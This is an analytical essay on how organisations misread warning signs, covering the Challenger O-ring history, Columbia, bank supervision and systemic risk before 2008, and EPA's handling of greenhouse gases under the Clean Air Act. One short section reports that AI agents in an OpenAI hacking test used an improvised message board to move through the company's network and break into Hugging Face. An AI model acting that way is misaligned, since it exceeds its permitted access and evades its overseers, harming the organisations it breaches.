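The engineers had originally expected no gas to reach the rings. By 1984 they accepted 0.090 inches of erosion, with a margin of about 5 percent. The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice that limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, responded with a "launch constraint", which required officials to deal with the problem before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row. He told the commission that dealing with the problem meant checking whether the latest damage was within NASA's "experience base". Under that rule, each shuttle that came home safely with damaged rings widened the range of damage that counted as normal.

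Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why engineers who did not know how the story would end found the signals unclear:

- Some were *mixed*, because a flight with damage preceded one with less or none. Gas damaged the rings in August 1984, for example, but the next two flights came back clean.
- Some were *weak*, because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol attributed the damage of January 1985 partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history.
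- Others became *routine*. On eight of the nine flights from April 1985 to mid-January 1986, hot gas or heat reached an O-ring somewhere on the boosters, and all nine shuttles landed safely.

The warnings also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern to one level of review. By the time the analysis reached the top level at headquarters, it was a single chart that did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. Senior officials relied on the project's own engineers for information, so they could miss how serious a problem was even if no one hid it from them.

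### How clear were the signals at the time?

Warning signs are easier to pick out after an accident, but there was already evidence linking cold to O-ring damage before Challenger launched. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, and Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees when it launched. In considering the engineers' advice, NASA and Thiokol managers looked at the earlier flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at 53 to 75 degrees with no obvious pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. The O-rings between segments had shown damage or signs of heat on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66 or above.

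The engineers had another plausible explanation for the damage. Before each launch, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joints, which could blow holes in the putty and let hot gas through. One of the first nine flights had damage between segments, compared with six of the 15 flights after NASA raised the air pressure. We can separate the two causes by comparing only those 15 later flights in the commission's flight table. All four of the cold ones had damage, but only two of the 11 warmer ones did. If temperature had no effect, all four cold flights would be among the damaged ones about once in 90 times. Evidence of a temperature effect was therefore available before the accident, although it is easier to find afterward, when analysts know which variable to check.

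A laboratory test that Thiokol reported in June 1985 also showed that the rings recovered more slowly at lower temperatures. Engineers squeezed a ring against metal and then pulled the metal away, as happens when a booster ignites. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The following month the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice president in writing that a failed joint could kill people.

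These documents partly answer the hindsight objection, because they show that some people read the signals correctly at the time. But investigators went looking for warnings about O-rings because O-rings had failed. Nobody has made a comparable count of the alarming memos about shuttle parts that never caused an accident. Without one, we cannot tell how often organizations are wrong to accept a recurring fault.

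### Calculation under schedule pressure

A rival explanation is that managers understood the danger and launched anyway to stay on schedule. Donald Kettl's *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a milder version, using James Q. Wilson's distinction between operators, managers and executives. Thiokol's engineers feared for the seals, NASA's executives needed the shuttle to look reliable, and the managers between them were already worried about delays. When Thiokol advised waiting for warmer weather, a NASA manager replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's management then overruled its engineers, and NASA's top executives never heard about the dispute. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center responsible for the boosters, summarizes the commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)"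 that the joints were dangerous.

Some testimony supports this reading. In December 1985, Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, although he was on a team still trying to solve it. When the commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

Vaughan started from the same explanation. After reading the commission's report, the sociologist expected to find "amoral, calculating managers", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But the records in the National Archives showed that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. Vaughan later told Times Higher Education for *Risk in the rules* that the original reading had been a "tremendous mistake". At NASA, a waiver was a step in the procedure, not a violation of it, and managers who had completed every step believed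 they had made the flight safe.

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) generalizes the argument. People usually choose what seems rational to them, but their organization's history and culture shape what seems rational. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which contained evidence that anyone had carefully weighed costs against benefits. NASA also stopped flying to fix faults that it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, which managers who routinely traded safety for the schedule would have been less likely to do.

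The managers seem to have believed the joints were as safe as they claimed, which suggests they were not gambling. In December 1982, NASA formally stopped counting the second O-ring as a reliable backup for the first. Yet managers kept treating it as one in their reviews, and several told the commission that they had believed it would work except in extreme cases. Their testimony was self-interested, but it matches what they had presented before the accident. Vaughan's account is therefore convincing for the years from 1981 to 1985, but less so for the night before the launch, when engineers told managers directly that the cold was dangerous.

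The two explanations also overlap. Vaughan accepts that pressure to launch mattered, through what she calls a culture of production. NASA's funding depended partly on meeting its schedule, so it stopped for obvious dangers but did not delay flights to study ambiguous ones thoroughly. On this view, punishing recklessness would do little good, because officials who normalize a danger do not think they are being reckless.

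### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The design did not allow for falling foam, but foam had hit shuttles for years and they had returned safely. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a similar piece and doubted that foam was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

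The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that the pattern behind Challenger had recurred. NASA had again treated a departure from the shuttle's design as a maintenance matter, under pressure to keep flying and with weak independent checks. After 1986, NASA had replaced managers, rewritten its review procedures, given astronauts a say in launches, and created a headquarters safety office. But the safety staff at each NASA center still got their funding from the programs they oversaw, and later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid other improvements.

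The board's finding does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison. But NASA's repeated decisions to accept foam strikes are documented, and they show that its habit of normalizing faults could survive a disaster and 17 years of attempted reform. They do not show that other agencies share this habit.

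### Early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's account of the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face describes a much faster misreading. A month after an OpenAI team first noticed agents using an improvised message board, a security tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, responders traced the activity on June 27 to agents using the board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided the test could continue. The company later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

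The agents were taking a hacking test, so suspicious activity on the network may have looked like part of the exercise. That would resemble the first reading of the fire at Mann Gulch more than the O-ring case, since OpenAI has not described a series of formal reviews that gradually raised the limit on acceptable behavior. OpenAI also made its admission after the break-in, when the significance of the message board was obvious. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had rightly dismissed in the same weeks.

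## Bank supervisors and systemic risk before 2008

NASA's reviewers judged a single machine, while bank supervisors, the officials who check that banks can repay their depositors, examined thousands of companies one at a time. The most damage in 2008 came from how those companies affected one another. *Systemic risk* is the risk that a large part of the financial system fails at once and cuts off credit and payments to people and businesses that did nothing wrong.

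### Sound banks in an unsound system

Supervisors had heard this problem described years earlier. Andrew Crockett, who headed the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization in Basel owned by central banks, distinguished two aims of supervision in a speech to a conference of banking supervisors, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000). Firm-level (microprudential) supervision tries to keep each bank from failing, mainly to protect its depositors. System-level (macroprudential) supervision tries to limit what financial distress costs the whole economy, so it is most concerned with banks that might fail together. Crockett compared the financial system to a portfolio of investments, in which a firm-level supervisor watches each investment separately and a system-level supervisor watches the total.

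The BIS economist Claudio Borio developed the distinction further in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003). He argued that a firm-level supervisor treats risk as coming from outside the banks, while a system-level supervisor expects banks to create some of it by reacting to one another. On that view, a system can fail even if every bank in it looks sound, because a step that protects one bank can hurt all of them when they take it together.

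Suppose a bank has assets of 100, which it paid for with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its owners' money, or *equity*. Its supervisor wants equity to be at least 10 percent of assets. If asset prices fall by 1 percent, the bank has assets of 99 and equity of 9. Equity of 9 is enough for assets of only 90, so the 1 percent loss forces the bank to sell 9, about 9 percent of what it owns, and use the money to repay debt.

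If every bank does this, prices fall again. Suppose that prices drop by 0.05 percent whenever the banks together sell 1 percent of their holdings:

| Round | Price fall | Assets after the fall | Equity | Sale needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 99.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.45% | 89.6 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.21% | 85.7 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.09% | 84.1 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

The banks end up with assets of about 83 each, and prices are down 1.8 percent, nearly twice the original fall. Yet after each round of sales, every bank reports a ratio of exactly 10 percent, so a supervisor who checks the banks one at a time finds nothing wrong. The rounds shrink only because these sales move prices so little. When prices fall by a given percentage, the banks have to sell about nine times that percentage of their holdings. If selling 1 percent of holdings lowers prices by more than about 0.11 percent, each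 round is therefore bigger than the last. In a panic, when buyers are scarce, sales can lower prices by much more than that.

Crockett, whom the supervisors had invited to speak, suspected that most of them still worked mainly at the level of the firm. Many of their statutes required them to protect depositors. Crockett also blamed an "understandable tendency to map tools, which necessarily operate on individual institutions, into goals", which is close to a definition of absorption.

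### Capital ratios and risk models

Bank supervisors' main tool was the capital ratio. Under the Basel Accord of 1988, banks needed capital, mostly equity with some long-term debt, equal to at least 8 percent of their assets after weighting them for risk. An ordinary home mortgage counted at half its value, so $100 of mortgages required $4 of capital. From the early 2000s, US rules counted the highest-rated mortgage securities at a fifth of their value, so $100 of those securities required $1.60.

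Large banks also used their own models to measure their trading risk. A common measure was *value at risk*, the loss that a bank should exceed on, for example, only one day in a hundred. Banks estimated it from past prices. Crockett objected that such methods mostly extrapolate from recent experience. After several calm years they show little risk, although banks and their customers borrow most in those years.

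The high ratings of mortgage securities also depended on the assumption that defaults in different places would not rise together. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) explains that banks divided a pool of mortgages into slices. The lowest slice absorbed the first 3 percent of losses, a middle slice the next 15 to 20 percent, and the top slice anything beyond that. Banks then pooled lower slices from many such securities and divided them again, and the new top slices often received high ratings too.

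Suppose the lowest slice of each pool covers the first 3 percent of losses and the middle slice covers the next 17 percent. If a pool loses 12 percent, its lowest slice is wiped out and its middle slice loses about half its value. A security made from the middle slices of many pools loses little if only a few pools do this badly. If house prices fall across the country and every pool loses 12 percent, that security also loses about half its value. Its lower slices absorb only the first 20 percent, so its supposedly safe top slice loses about 40 percent of its own value. Each bank's ratio and rating could look fine until many borrowers defaulted together.

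### Bear Stearns

From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers and securities markets, ran a program that supervised five of the biggest investment banks as whole companies: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. In return, the firms' brokerage arms could calculate their required capital by an alternative method. The program was voluntary, and the firms joined because it spared their European businesses supervision by the European Union, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*.

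In March 2008 Bear Stearns reported capital of 11.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, down from as much as 21.4 percent in April 2006 but still above the 10 percent that the SEC expected. The firm ran short of cash rather than capital. It depended on lenders renewing its short-term loans, and in the week of March 10 they stopped, even when it offered good collateral. Its pool of ready money fell from about $18 billion on Monday to $2 billion on Thursday. By Sunday it had agreed to be sold to JPMorgan Chase, with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

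That September, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), by the SEC Office of Inspector General, reported that the firm had met the program's capital and liquidity requirements. SEC staff had known for years that Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings were growing past its internal limits, but did not press it to reduce them. The auditors found no record that staff had discussed with the firm what would happen if the mortgage market lost liquidity while the mortgages themselves deteriorated.

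According to a footnote in the audit, the program's written goal included acting on weaknesses that might endanger "the broader financial system", but none of the criteria the SEC used to judge the program directly concerned a firm's failure and its effect on that system. The program could therefore have met every criterion without achieving its stated purpose.

The auditors did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and some of the failures they found were in ordinary supervision. A diligent supervisor of individual firms would have enforced the mortgage limits, but still would not have known how many other firms depended on the same lenders.

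### What the Federal Reserve discussed

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a broader responsibility that included containing systemic risk. Its Federal Open Market Committee meets eight times a year to set interest rates and publishes full transcripts five years later. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) used these transcripts to study why policymakers were so slow to recognize the crisis. In an earlier version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they describe applying topic modeling, a statistical technique that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to the transcripts from 2000 to 2008 and then reading the passages closely.

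Macroeconomics, the study of growth, inflation and employment, dominated the meetings throughout. Policymakers discussed house prices, subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) and the securities that banks made from them, but they discussed them separately. They did not see how falling house prices could cause foreclosures, which would damage the securities and threaten the banks and then the economy. They showed little awareness of a serious meltdown even after Lehman Brothers collapsed on September 15, 2008, and the next day they left interest rates unchanged. Fligstein and colleagues see this as a failure of sensemaking, in which economists interpreted worrying facts through a theory that had little place for them.

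Golub and colleagues found that in the meetings from 2003 to 2007, participants typically used words related to inflation hundreds of times, but rarely mentioned subprime mortgages or the new securities until 2007. They also describe the committee's special discussion of housing in June 2005. One staff economist estimated that houses might be overpriced by as much as 20 percent, and Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, reported that supervisory staff there saw parts of the Florida market as "an accident waiting to happen". Another economist used the Fed's main forecasting model to argue that a fall in prices would be manageable. In that model, house prices affected the economy mainly by making households feel richer or poorer. Most members were reassured by the end of the discussion.

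In December 2006 the committee's chairman, Ben Bernanke, noted that the weak sectors, housing and cars, made up about 15 percent of the economy. That share is a sensible basis for estimating how much a housing slump would reduce output, but it does not measure how much banks had borrowed to buy mortgage securities, the debt that would force them to sell.

Interest-rate setters naturally talk about inflation, and these transcripts cannot show what the Fed's bank supervisors thought. But Golub and colleagues found that senior staff from the supervision division took part in only four meetings between 1996 and 2007. One of those concerned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly failed in 1998 after borrowing heavily to trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices). The Fed arranged a rescue by the fund's lenders because it feared a chain of defaults. One governor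 called this "an important episode for us to study", but members mentioned it in only two regular meetings over the next eight years.

Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts* counts five people who broadly understood the situation that year. So the information was available inside the Fed, but it did not change the committee's shared view in time.

### Putting the four questions to both bodies

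| | SEC program | Federal Reserve committee |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | Weakness at a firm | A slowdown in housing |
| Old tool | Capital and liquidity requirements | The interest rate |
| Old measure of success | The firm's own ratios | Inflation and growth |
| Feature dropped | Lenders and firms all pulling back together | Losses spreading through banks' borrowing |

Both bodies fit the problem into their existing missions and left out nearly the same feature of it, although one employed mainly lawyers and examiners and the other mainly economists. The omission did harm, because capital requirements suited to a single troubled firm gave no warning of many firms pulling back at once, and a central bank cannot raise interest rates for mortgage securities alone.

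### Other explanations

One rival explanation is a belief in deregulation. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed until 2006, thought that banks' self-interest protected the system better than regulators could, and told Congress in October 2008 that this had been a mistake. Golub and colleagues describe a broader outlook, shared by Bernanke, that the Fed should control inflation, leave most risks to market discipline, and clean up after a bubble bursts. That outlook explains well why the Fed did not ask for stronger powers, but less well why members missed the connections, since Greenspan had publicly warned in 2005 that the failure of one big derivatives dealer could cause losses for others.

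The financial industry's influence is harder to test. Golub and colleagues found no sign of corruption in the Fed's documents, but they point out that documents written for eventual publication would be unlikely to contain any. Regulators may also have adopted the industry's way of thinking without noticing. The SEC's voluntary program, which firms could leave at any time, is better evidence of industry influence than anything in the transcripts.

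Divided jurisdiction clearly mattered. The Fed shared bank supervision with two other federal agencies, while the SEC supervised the investment banks through its CSE program. *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), issued when SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the program, attributed its main failings to the lack of any agency with specific legal authority over these companies. The Fed was also short of information. According to the Levy Institute (2024), it learned what collateral it had accepted in its emergency lending only after making the loans. In Britain, a single agency, the Financial Services Authority, supervised banks, brokers and insurers, but British banks failed too. Putting every firm under one supervisor is therefore not enough if that supervisor still examines them one by one.

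The Bank of England poses a different problem for the theory. A competency trap cannot explain why its warnings had little effect, because it had no practiced supervisory tool to fall back on. It had lost its power to supervise banks in 1997 and could not order them to hold more capital, but it kept a general responsibility for financial stability and published regular reports on threats to the system. In the spring of 2007 it warned that markets were underpricing risk and that the system had become more vulnerable to a sudden change in conditions. Its governor, Mervyn King, later compared the Bank to a church whose congregation comes for weddings and burials but "ignores the sermons in between". This defense is only partly convincing, because the same reports still described the British financial system as highly resilient.

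Officials elsewhere also knew the idea. Borio and White (2004) first presented *Whither monetary and financial stability?* at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2003. But officials had little data for applying it. The BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) pointed out that existing indicators were mostly firm-level figures added together, so they did not show how firms' weaknesses would interact. Knight (2006), in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, reported progress since Crockett's speech but also remaining analytical, institutional and political hurdles. Absorption therefore seems to have resulted less from ignorance than from a lack of ways to act on what officials knew. An official who accepted Crockett's argument in 2005 would still have had ratios to check and no procedure for the system as a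 whole.

### What changed after 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the Treasury secretary and the heads of the main financial regulators look for threats to the whole system. The council can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. It did this to four companies in 2013 and 2014, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. A judge overturned the MetLife decision in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three.

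Each year the Fed also tests the largest banks against a single hypothetical recession. This can reveal that many banks hold the same vulnerable assets, which separate examinations miss. But the calculation assumes that banks do not shrink, so it leaves out the rounds of forced selling in the table above. The test's scenarios can also miss the next danger. In the years before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Fed's severe scenarios had interest rates falling. The bank, which was not yet subject to the test, failed because rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

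New capital rules follow Crockett's advice more directly. Borio later described two dimensions of the system-level approach: how risk is spread among firms at a given moment and how it builds up over time. To address the first, the largest global banks must hold extra capital because their failure would do more harm. To address the second, regulators can require a *countercyclical buffer*, which they raise in good years and release in bad ones. If the supervisor of the bank in the example lowered the required ratio from 10 percent to 9, the bank could hold equity of 9 against assets of 99 and would not have to sell anything.

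Britain has come closer to redefining the mission. Parliament returned bank supervision to the Bank of England and gave the Bank's new Financial Policy Committee a legal duty to protect the system and the power to set the countercyclical buffer. The committee cut the buffer to zero when the pandemic struck in March 2020 and had raised it to 2 percent by July 2023. The United States gained many of the same tools but has used them less. It began 2026 with its buffer at zero, where it had been since the Fed adopted it, and with no nonbank company under the council's special supervision. In December 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who chairs the council, said the council would give more weight to economic growth and to removing burdensome rules. The Fed had already announced plans to cut its supervision staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

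## Greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act

Bank supervisors examined firms one at a time because their powers and procedures were designed for that. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar limit when it took up global warming. Its main tool was the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to deal with smog, soot and other pollution that harms people who breathe it. Since 1998, EPA has changed its position three times on whether the Act also covers greenhouse gases.

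### How the Act handles a pollutant

Congress gave EPA three main kinds of power. First, for widespread pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, EPA limits the concentration in outdoor air, and each state plans how to stay under the limit. Second, EPA limits emissions from new vehicles and from categories of industrial plants to what available technology can achieve. Third, amendments from 1977 and 1990 require permits for large facilities. A company that builds or substantially expands a facility needs a construction permit if the facility could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons in certain industries, and it must install the best available controls. Any facility that could emit 100 tons a year also needs an operating permit.

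These powers suit pollution that is worst near its source. Even with such pollution, TVA had been able to meet a local limit by building taller smokestacks. Congress addressed this in 1990 by capping total sulfur dioxide from power plants and letting companies trade allowances. The House passed a similar plan for greenhouse gases in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

Carbon dioxide fits the older powers badly. It mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a ton from Ohio warms Ohio no more than a ton from Shanghai does, and no state can lower the concentration over its own territory. Ordinary heating also produces it in vast amounts. By EPA's standard emission factors, a gas boiler releases about 118 pounds of carbon dioxide, but only 0.1 pounds of nitrogen oxides, for every million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel. Suppose an apartment building has a boiler that burns 500,000 Btu an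 hour. EPA normally counts what equipment would emit if it ran all year:

- Fuel: 0.5 million Btu × 8,760 hours = 4,380 million Btu
- Nitrogen oxides: 4,380 × 0.1 = 438 pounds, or about 0.2 tons
- Carbon dioxide: 4,380 × 118 = about 517,000 pounds, or 258 tons

The boiler already exceeds the 250-ton threshold for carbon dioxide, but it would have to be more than a thousand times as big to reach that threshold for nitrogen oxides. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* lists hospitals and restaurants among the small sources that the permit thresholds would cover.

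### From refusal to regulation

EPA did not set out to regulate greenhouse gases. In 1998 its general counsel wrote that carbon dioxide was within the agency's authority, and the next year 19 organizations petitioned it to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). EPA refused the petition in 2003, under President George W. Bush, after a new general counsel concluded that the agency lacked this authority. It relied partly on the Supreme Court's 2000 ruling that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes, and added that regulating would be unwise even if the law allowed it.

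Massachusetts and 11 other states sued, and in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four. Congress had defined an air pollutant to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air, and the majority held that greenhouse gases plainly qualified. EPA could still decline to regulate, but only for reasons connected to whether the gases endanger people. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that this reading made everything airborne a pollutant.

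The agency's leaders remained reluctant, and in 2008 Stephen Johnson, Bush's last EPA administrator, called the Act "ill-suited for the task of regulating global greenhouse gases". In 2009, under President Obama, EPA issued its *endangerment finding*, a formal judgment that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that motor vehicles contribute to the danger. The agency defined the pollution as the worldwide concentration of the gases, and calculated that American vehicles produced about 4 percent of global emissions and 23 percent of U.S. emissions.

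An endangerment finding obliges EPA to set standards, and in 2010 the agency set them for cars and light trucks. The Act's vehicle provisions suited the new problem well because EPA's laboratories had long measured the carbon in exhaust to calculate fuel economy, and carmakers were used to meeting standards averaged across the vehicles they sold. A federal appeals court upheld the finding and the standards in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to review either.

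### Permits at 250 tons and at 100,000

The vehicle standards also brought the permit programs into play. EPA had long taken the position that once it regulated a pollutant under any part of the Act, a facility that emitted enough of it needed a permit. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court repeated EPA's own estimates of what that would mean for greenhouse gases at the thresholds Congress had written:

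| | Before | With greenhouse gases at 100 or 250 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Officials' cost of handling them | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Facilities that need operating permits | under 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Officials' cost of handling them | $62 million | $21 billion |

The cost per construction permit would have risen only slightly, from about $15,000 to about $18,000. The problem was the number of permits, which would have delayed construction for years. The newly covered facilities would also have had to spend $147 billion on operating permits, or about $24,000 per facility.

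In the *Tailoring Rule* of 2010, EPA replaced the statute's emission thresholds for greenhouse gases with its own. A new facility needed a permit because of its greenhouse gases only if it could emit at least 100,000 tons a year, and an expansion only if it added at least 75,000. EPA expected about 900 more construction permits a year and about 550 facilities that would need an operating permit for the first time. At the old cost per permit, the extra construction permits would have cost officials roughly $14 million a year, instead of $1.5 billion under the statute's thresholds.

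Five justices held that EPA could not do this. Scalia wrote for them that an agency may not rewrite "unambiguous statutory terms" to make a program workable, and that if the literal numbers gave absurd results, Congress had not meant greenhouse gases to trigger permits at all. Justice Stephen Breyer and three others agreed that the literal result was absurd but thought courts should read an exception for small sources into the statute. Seven justices also let EPA require greenhouse-gas controls at facilities that needed a construction permit anyway because of another pollutant.

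EPA lost little in practice. It could still regulate greenhouse gases from facilities that needed permits for other pollutants, which accounted for 83 percent of stationary-source emissions. The facilities it lost accounted for another 3 percent. The legal reasoning mattered more, because Scalia wrote that courts should be skeptical when an agency claims to find in an old statute the power to regulate a large part of the economy.

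### The major-questions doctrine and Loper Bright

The Supreme Court turned that skepticism into a rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The case concerned the Clean Power Plan of 2015, in which EPA set emission limits for existing power plants under a section of the Act that refers to the "best system of emission reduction". For decades EPA had interpreted that phrase to mean equipment or practices at the plant itself. The plan instead assumed that owners would generate less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and sun. Its limit for existing coal plants, 1,305 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, was stricter than the 1,400 for new ones. Owners could comply by running coal plants less, building cleaner plants or buying credits.

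The Court ruled, six to three, that Congress had not given EPA this power. It applied the *major-questions doctrine*, under which an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Signs that the doctrine applies include a new power found in an old statute, a claim outside the agency's usual expertise, and a policy that Congress has considered and declined to enact. In the preceding year, the Court had used similar reasoning against a public health agency's ban on evictions and OSHA's rule that large employers require vaccination or testing. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress writes broad laws so that agencies can deal with problems it has not foreseen.

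*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller claims as well. It overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 case about EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act. Under *Chevron*, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may give weight to the agency's view but need not adopt it. Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits, and the courts then check only that the agency stays within bounds.

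When an agency stretches an old law to claim a large new power, ambiguity in the law counts against it. Even for a modest claim, it has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. The major-questions doctrine has no fixed threshold, so agency lawyers cannot be sure beforehand which test will apply. The safest course is to stay close to what the agency has always done, which gives officials a legal reason, apart from culture or habit, to fit new problems into existing work. The same is true of any agency with an old, general statute, including the FTC if it wants to act on AI.

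EPA won in court on vehicles, where it applied the Clean Air Act as Congress had written it, and on facilities that already needed permits. It lost when it tried to adapt the Act to greenhouse gases by changing the permit thresholds and redefining "system of emission reduction."

### EPA disclaims the problem

In February 2026, under President Trump, EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) rests on three arguments. EPA now reads "air pollution" in the Act's vehicle section to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It says the major-questions doctrine supports that reading. It also argues that vehicle standards are futile, because eliminating all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less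 than the measurement error.

EPA had also proposed arguing that climate science was too uncertain, citing a report by five scientists the Energy Department had recruited. In January a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership when it set up the group. EPA left the scientific argument out of the final rule.

Any one country's vehicles, power plants or factories produce a small share of global emissions, so applying the futility argument to each source alone could excuse all of them. The reasoning is similar to that of a supervisor who finds each bank sound and concludes that the banking system is sound. In the 2009 finding, the EPA had answered the argument by saying that "contributors must do their part". The opposing view is that Congress is unlikely to have imposed large costs on car buyers for a benefit too small to detect, and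 that a worldwide problem needs a decision by legislators.

Seventeen health and environmental organizations sued on the day EPA published the rule. Twenty-four states and a number of cities and counties sued in March, while West Virginia and 24 other states asked to join on EPA's side. According to Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law program (EELP), challengers also asked EPA to reconsider because it had relied on modeling it produced after public comment closed. A group of young people asked the appeals court to suspend the repeal during the case. *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding* (Guillén, 2026) reports their estimate that cars sold in the meantime could add 942 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. The Climate Litigation Database's docket for *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) shows no ruling on that request by August 11. The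 court had not scheduled oral argument when Senators Cruz and Lummis filed a brief supporting EPA.

The outcome could last much longer than earlier reversals. When courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of a statute, one administration could drop its predecessor's interpretation and the next could restore it. After *Loper Bright*, if the courts agree that EPA's new reading is the best one, no later administration can regulate greenhouse gases under that section unless Congress changes the law. The courts may also permanently reject EPA's reading. The challengers can cite *Massachusetts*, in which the justices interpreted the same section, and *Loper Bright* left earlier rulings in place.

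EPA (2026) then turned to power plants, announcing on September 14 the repeal of most of its 2024 carbon standards for them and proposing to drop the rest. Those standards had relied on capturing carbon at the plant, partly to comply with *West Virginia*. Jones (2026) reported in *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits* that the repeal would take effect on November 16 and that opponents had already sued.

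Meanwhile, the Justice Department took a different position in a case in which Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies in state court for the costs of climate change. It told the Supreme Court that such suits would displace EPA as the country's "primary domestic regulator" of these emissions. If EPA has no authority over the emissions, the companies lose one of their better arguments against state lawsuits. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, suggested that the case was why the power-plant repeal had stalled at the White House, but EPA released the repeal three weeks before the October 5 argument.

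### Was stretching the Act worthwhile?

*Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence 2014) is the best-known defense of what EPA did before 2026. Freeman and Spence, both law professors, observe that a polarized Congress rarely updates its regulatory laws, so agencies face new problems with statutes that fit them poorly. Their two cases are EPA's work on climate and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's efforts to apply a 1935 law to modern electricity markets. In their account, agencies in this position move cautiously and adjust to what the president, the courts and Congress will tolerate, rather than simply grabbing power. They conclude that agencies are better suited than courts to adapt old statutes to new problems, and that judges should defer to agencies more when Congress does not act.

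The Tailoring Rule fits their description, because EPA used it to regulate far fewer facilities than the statute's numerical thresholds would have required. Freeman worked on climate policy in the Obama White House, so she is not a neutral observer, and the courts have since become less deferential to agencies.

Stretching an old law can also lead to a better one. A review of the article in Jotwell gives the example of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, which Congress passed to keep waterways open to ships. The act banned dumping refuse in navigable waters, and in the 1960s and early 1970s federal lawyers used that ban against industrial pollution. Congress passed a full water-pollution law in 1972. Some supporters of the 2009 bill hoped the threat of EPA regulation would likewise lead to a new law on greenhouse gases, but it did not.

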